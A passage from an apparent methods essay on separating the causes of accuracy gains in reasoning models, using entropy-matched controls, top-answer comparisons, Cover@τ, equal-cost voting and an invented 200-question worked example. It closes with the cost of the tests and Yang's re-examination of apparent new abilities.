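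Matching entropy on each question separately also matters because the same temperature affects questions differently. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* finds that harder questions are less likely to share an efficient temperature, although this tendency grows only slowly with difficulty. A single temperature may match the average entropy but make outputs too random on some questions and not random enough on others.

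### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the result to expect from each test if only one explanation is true. The tests apply to single answers before any selection, except in the row on equal cost.

| Test | Shift towards right answers | Wider spread | Better selection | More readable answers | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only readable answers | Gain remains | Gain remains | No gain to explain | Gain disappears | Gain may remain |
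| Compare top answers | More turn right than wrong, unless right answers already led | No change | No change | No change | About as many turn wrong as right |
| Cover@τ above 0.5 | Rises or stays level | Never rises | No change | Can rise if blanks count as wrong | No lasting change |
| Original model at matched entropy | Less accurate than new method | Equally accurate | Equally accurate | Less accurate if blanks count as wrong | No lasting difference |
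| Voting at equal cost | New method can win | New method has no advantage | Same result if both use the same rule | New method can win if many old answers are blank | No lasting difference |
| Subtract guessing | Gain remains | Gain may shrink | No gain to explain | Gain remains | Gain may remain |
| Paired interval in a repeat | Above zero | Above zero | Includes zero | Above zero | Usually includes zero |

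No single row separates all five explanations. In the entropy test, for example, a gain from readability looks like a shift towards right answers until the blank answers are removed.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a model answers 200 questions 100 times each, both before and after applying a method that makes it reason for longer. The questions fall into four groups.

| Questions | Answers before | Answers after |
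|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 right | 100 right |
| 40 | 10 right, 70 for one wrong answer, 10 for each of two others | 18 right, 46 for the same wrong answer, 18 for each of the others |
| 20 | 20 right, 60 for one wrong answer, 20 for another | 60 right, 20 for each wrong answer |
| 20 | 45 right, 5 wrong, 50 unfinished | 81 right, 9 wrong, 10 unfinished |

Mean accuracy rises from 68.5% to 77.7%, a gain of 9.2 points. In the last group, 90% of finished answers are right both before and after, so the whole gain there comes from finishing more answers. Across all groups, accuracy among finished answers rises from 73.0% to 78.6%, which accounts for 5.6 points of the overall gain. The other 3.6 points come from finishing more answers.

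The top answer changes from wrong to right on the 20 questions in the third group and never changes the other way. The share of questions where at least 60% of readable answers are correct rises from 70% to 80%. Flattening can't explain either result.

The entropy-matched control then separates the effect of spread from that of the shift. Entropy has risen only in the second group, and flattening the old answers there with β of about 0.48 reproduces the new ones almost exactly. This raises accuracy to 74.6%, so spread accounts for 1.6 points and the shift for the other 4.0. Flattening the answers to all the questions with the same β, about 0.69, matches the average entropy but raises accuracy by only about half a point, so this cruder control would miss most of the effect of spread.

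Suppose the new method uses three times as many tokens as the old one. A vote among three answers from the old method, ignoring unfinished ones, is right 70.6% of the time, about seven points less than a single answer from the new method. Suppose also that the model never answers the 80 harder questions correctly without reasoning, so there are no correct guesses to subtract. The paired 95% interval for the full gain is about 7 to 11 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

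A paper could truthfully report the full 9.2-point gain, but less than half of it comes from a shift towards right answers. Someone who already gives the original model enough tokens to finish would gain less from the new method.

### Limits of the tests

The full set of tests takes a lot of compute. The example needs 40,000 answers before adding any temperature controls. Qwen3.5-4B used 27,000 tokens per answer on competition problems in the earlier experiments, and at that length the example would take more than a billion tokens. Adding questions usually narrows the interval for the average gain more than adding answers does, but the top-answer test needs many answers to each question. For an agent that works for hours on one task, researchers may only be able to run a few attempts, which is enough for a paired comparison of mean accuracy but too few to identify top answers.

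Some developers don't let users change the temperature. Liu and colleagues couldn't set it for OpenAI's o1 models, so they had to use the average of 20 answers in place of a score at temperature 0. The control based on saved answers still works, since it needs only final answers. Hidden traces are a bigger obstacle to checking whether the reasoning is valid or forcing an answer partway through. Comparisons at equal compute are still possible if the developer reports how many hidden tokens the model used.

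Essays and designs have no most common answer, because two good ones will almost never match. Programs are easier, since a researcher can group those that give the same outputs on a set of inputs. Proofs can be marked right or wrong, so Cover@τ and pass^k still apply, but grouping different proofs of the same theorem requires judgment. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that Cover@τ also counts right answers reached through bad reasoning.

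When a gain has several causes, the amount attributed to each can depend on the order in which a researcher removes them. Suppose the share of finished answers doubles from 40% to 80%, and accuracy among finished answers rises from 50% to 75%. Mean accuracy then rises from 20% to 60%. Yang's formula uses the old finishing rate to calculate the accuracy gain, so 30 points are attributed to finishing and 10 to accuracy. Using the new rate instead attributes 20 points to each. Reporting both results would show how much the split depends on the order.

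Yang's results also show that many apparent new abilities can disappear under closer checks. Yang examined 144 cases in which the trained model solved a physics problem that its starting version had failed in all eight completed attempts. In 121 of these cases, Yang drew 56 more answers from the starting version, which solved 87 of the problems. Among the other 34 cases, 22 disappeared when Yang generated the original answers again, nine differed only in the form of the answer, and three reflected a real difference in the physics. Two of the 23 cases outside this group also reflected a real difference.
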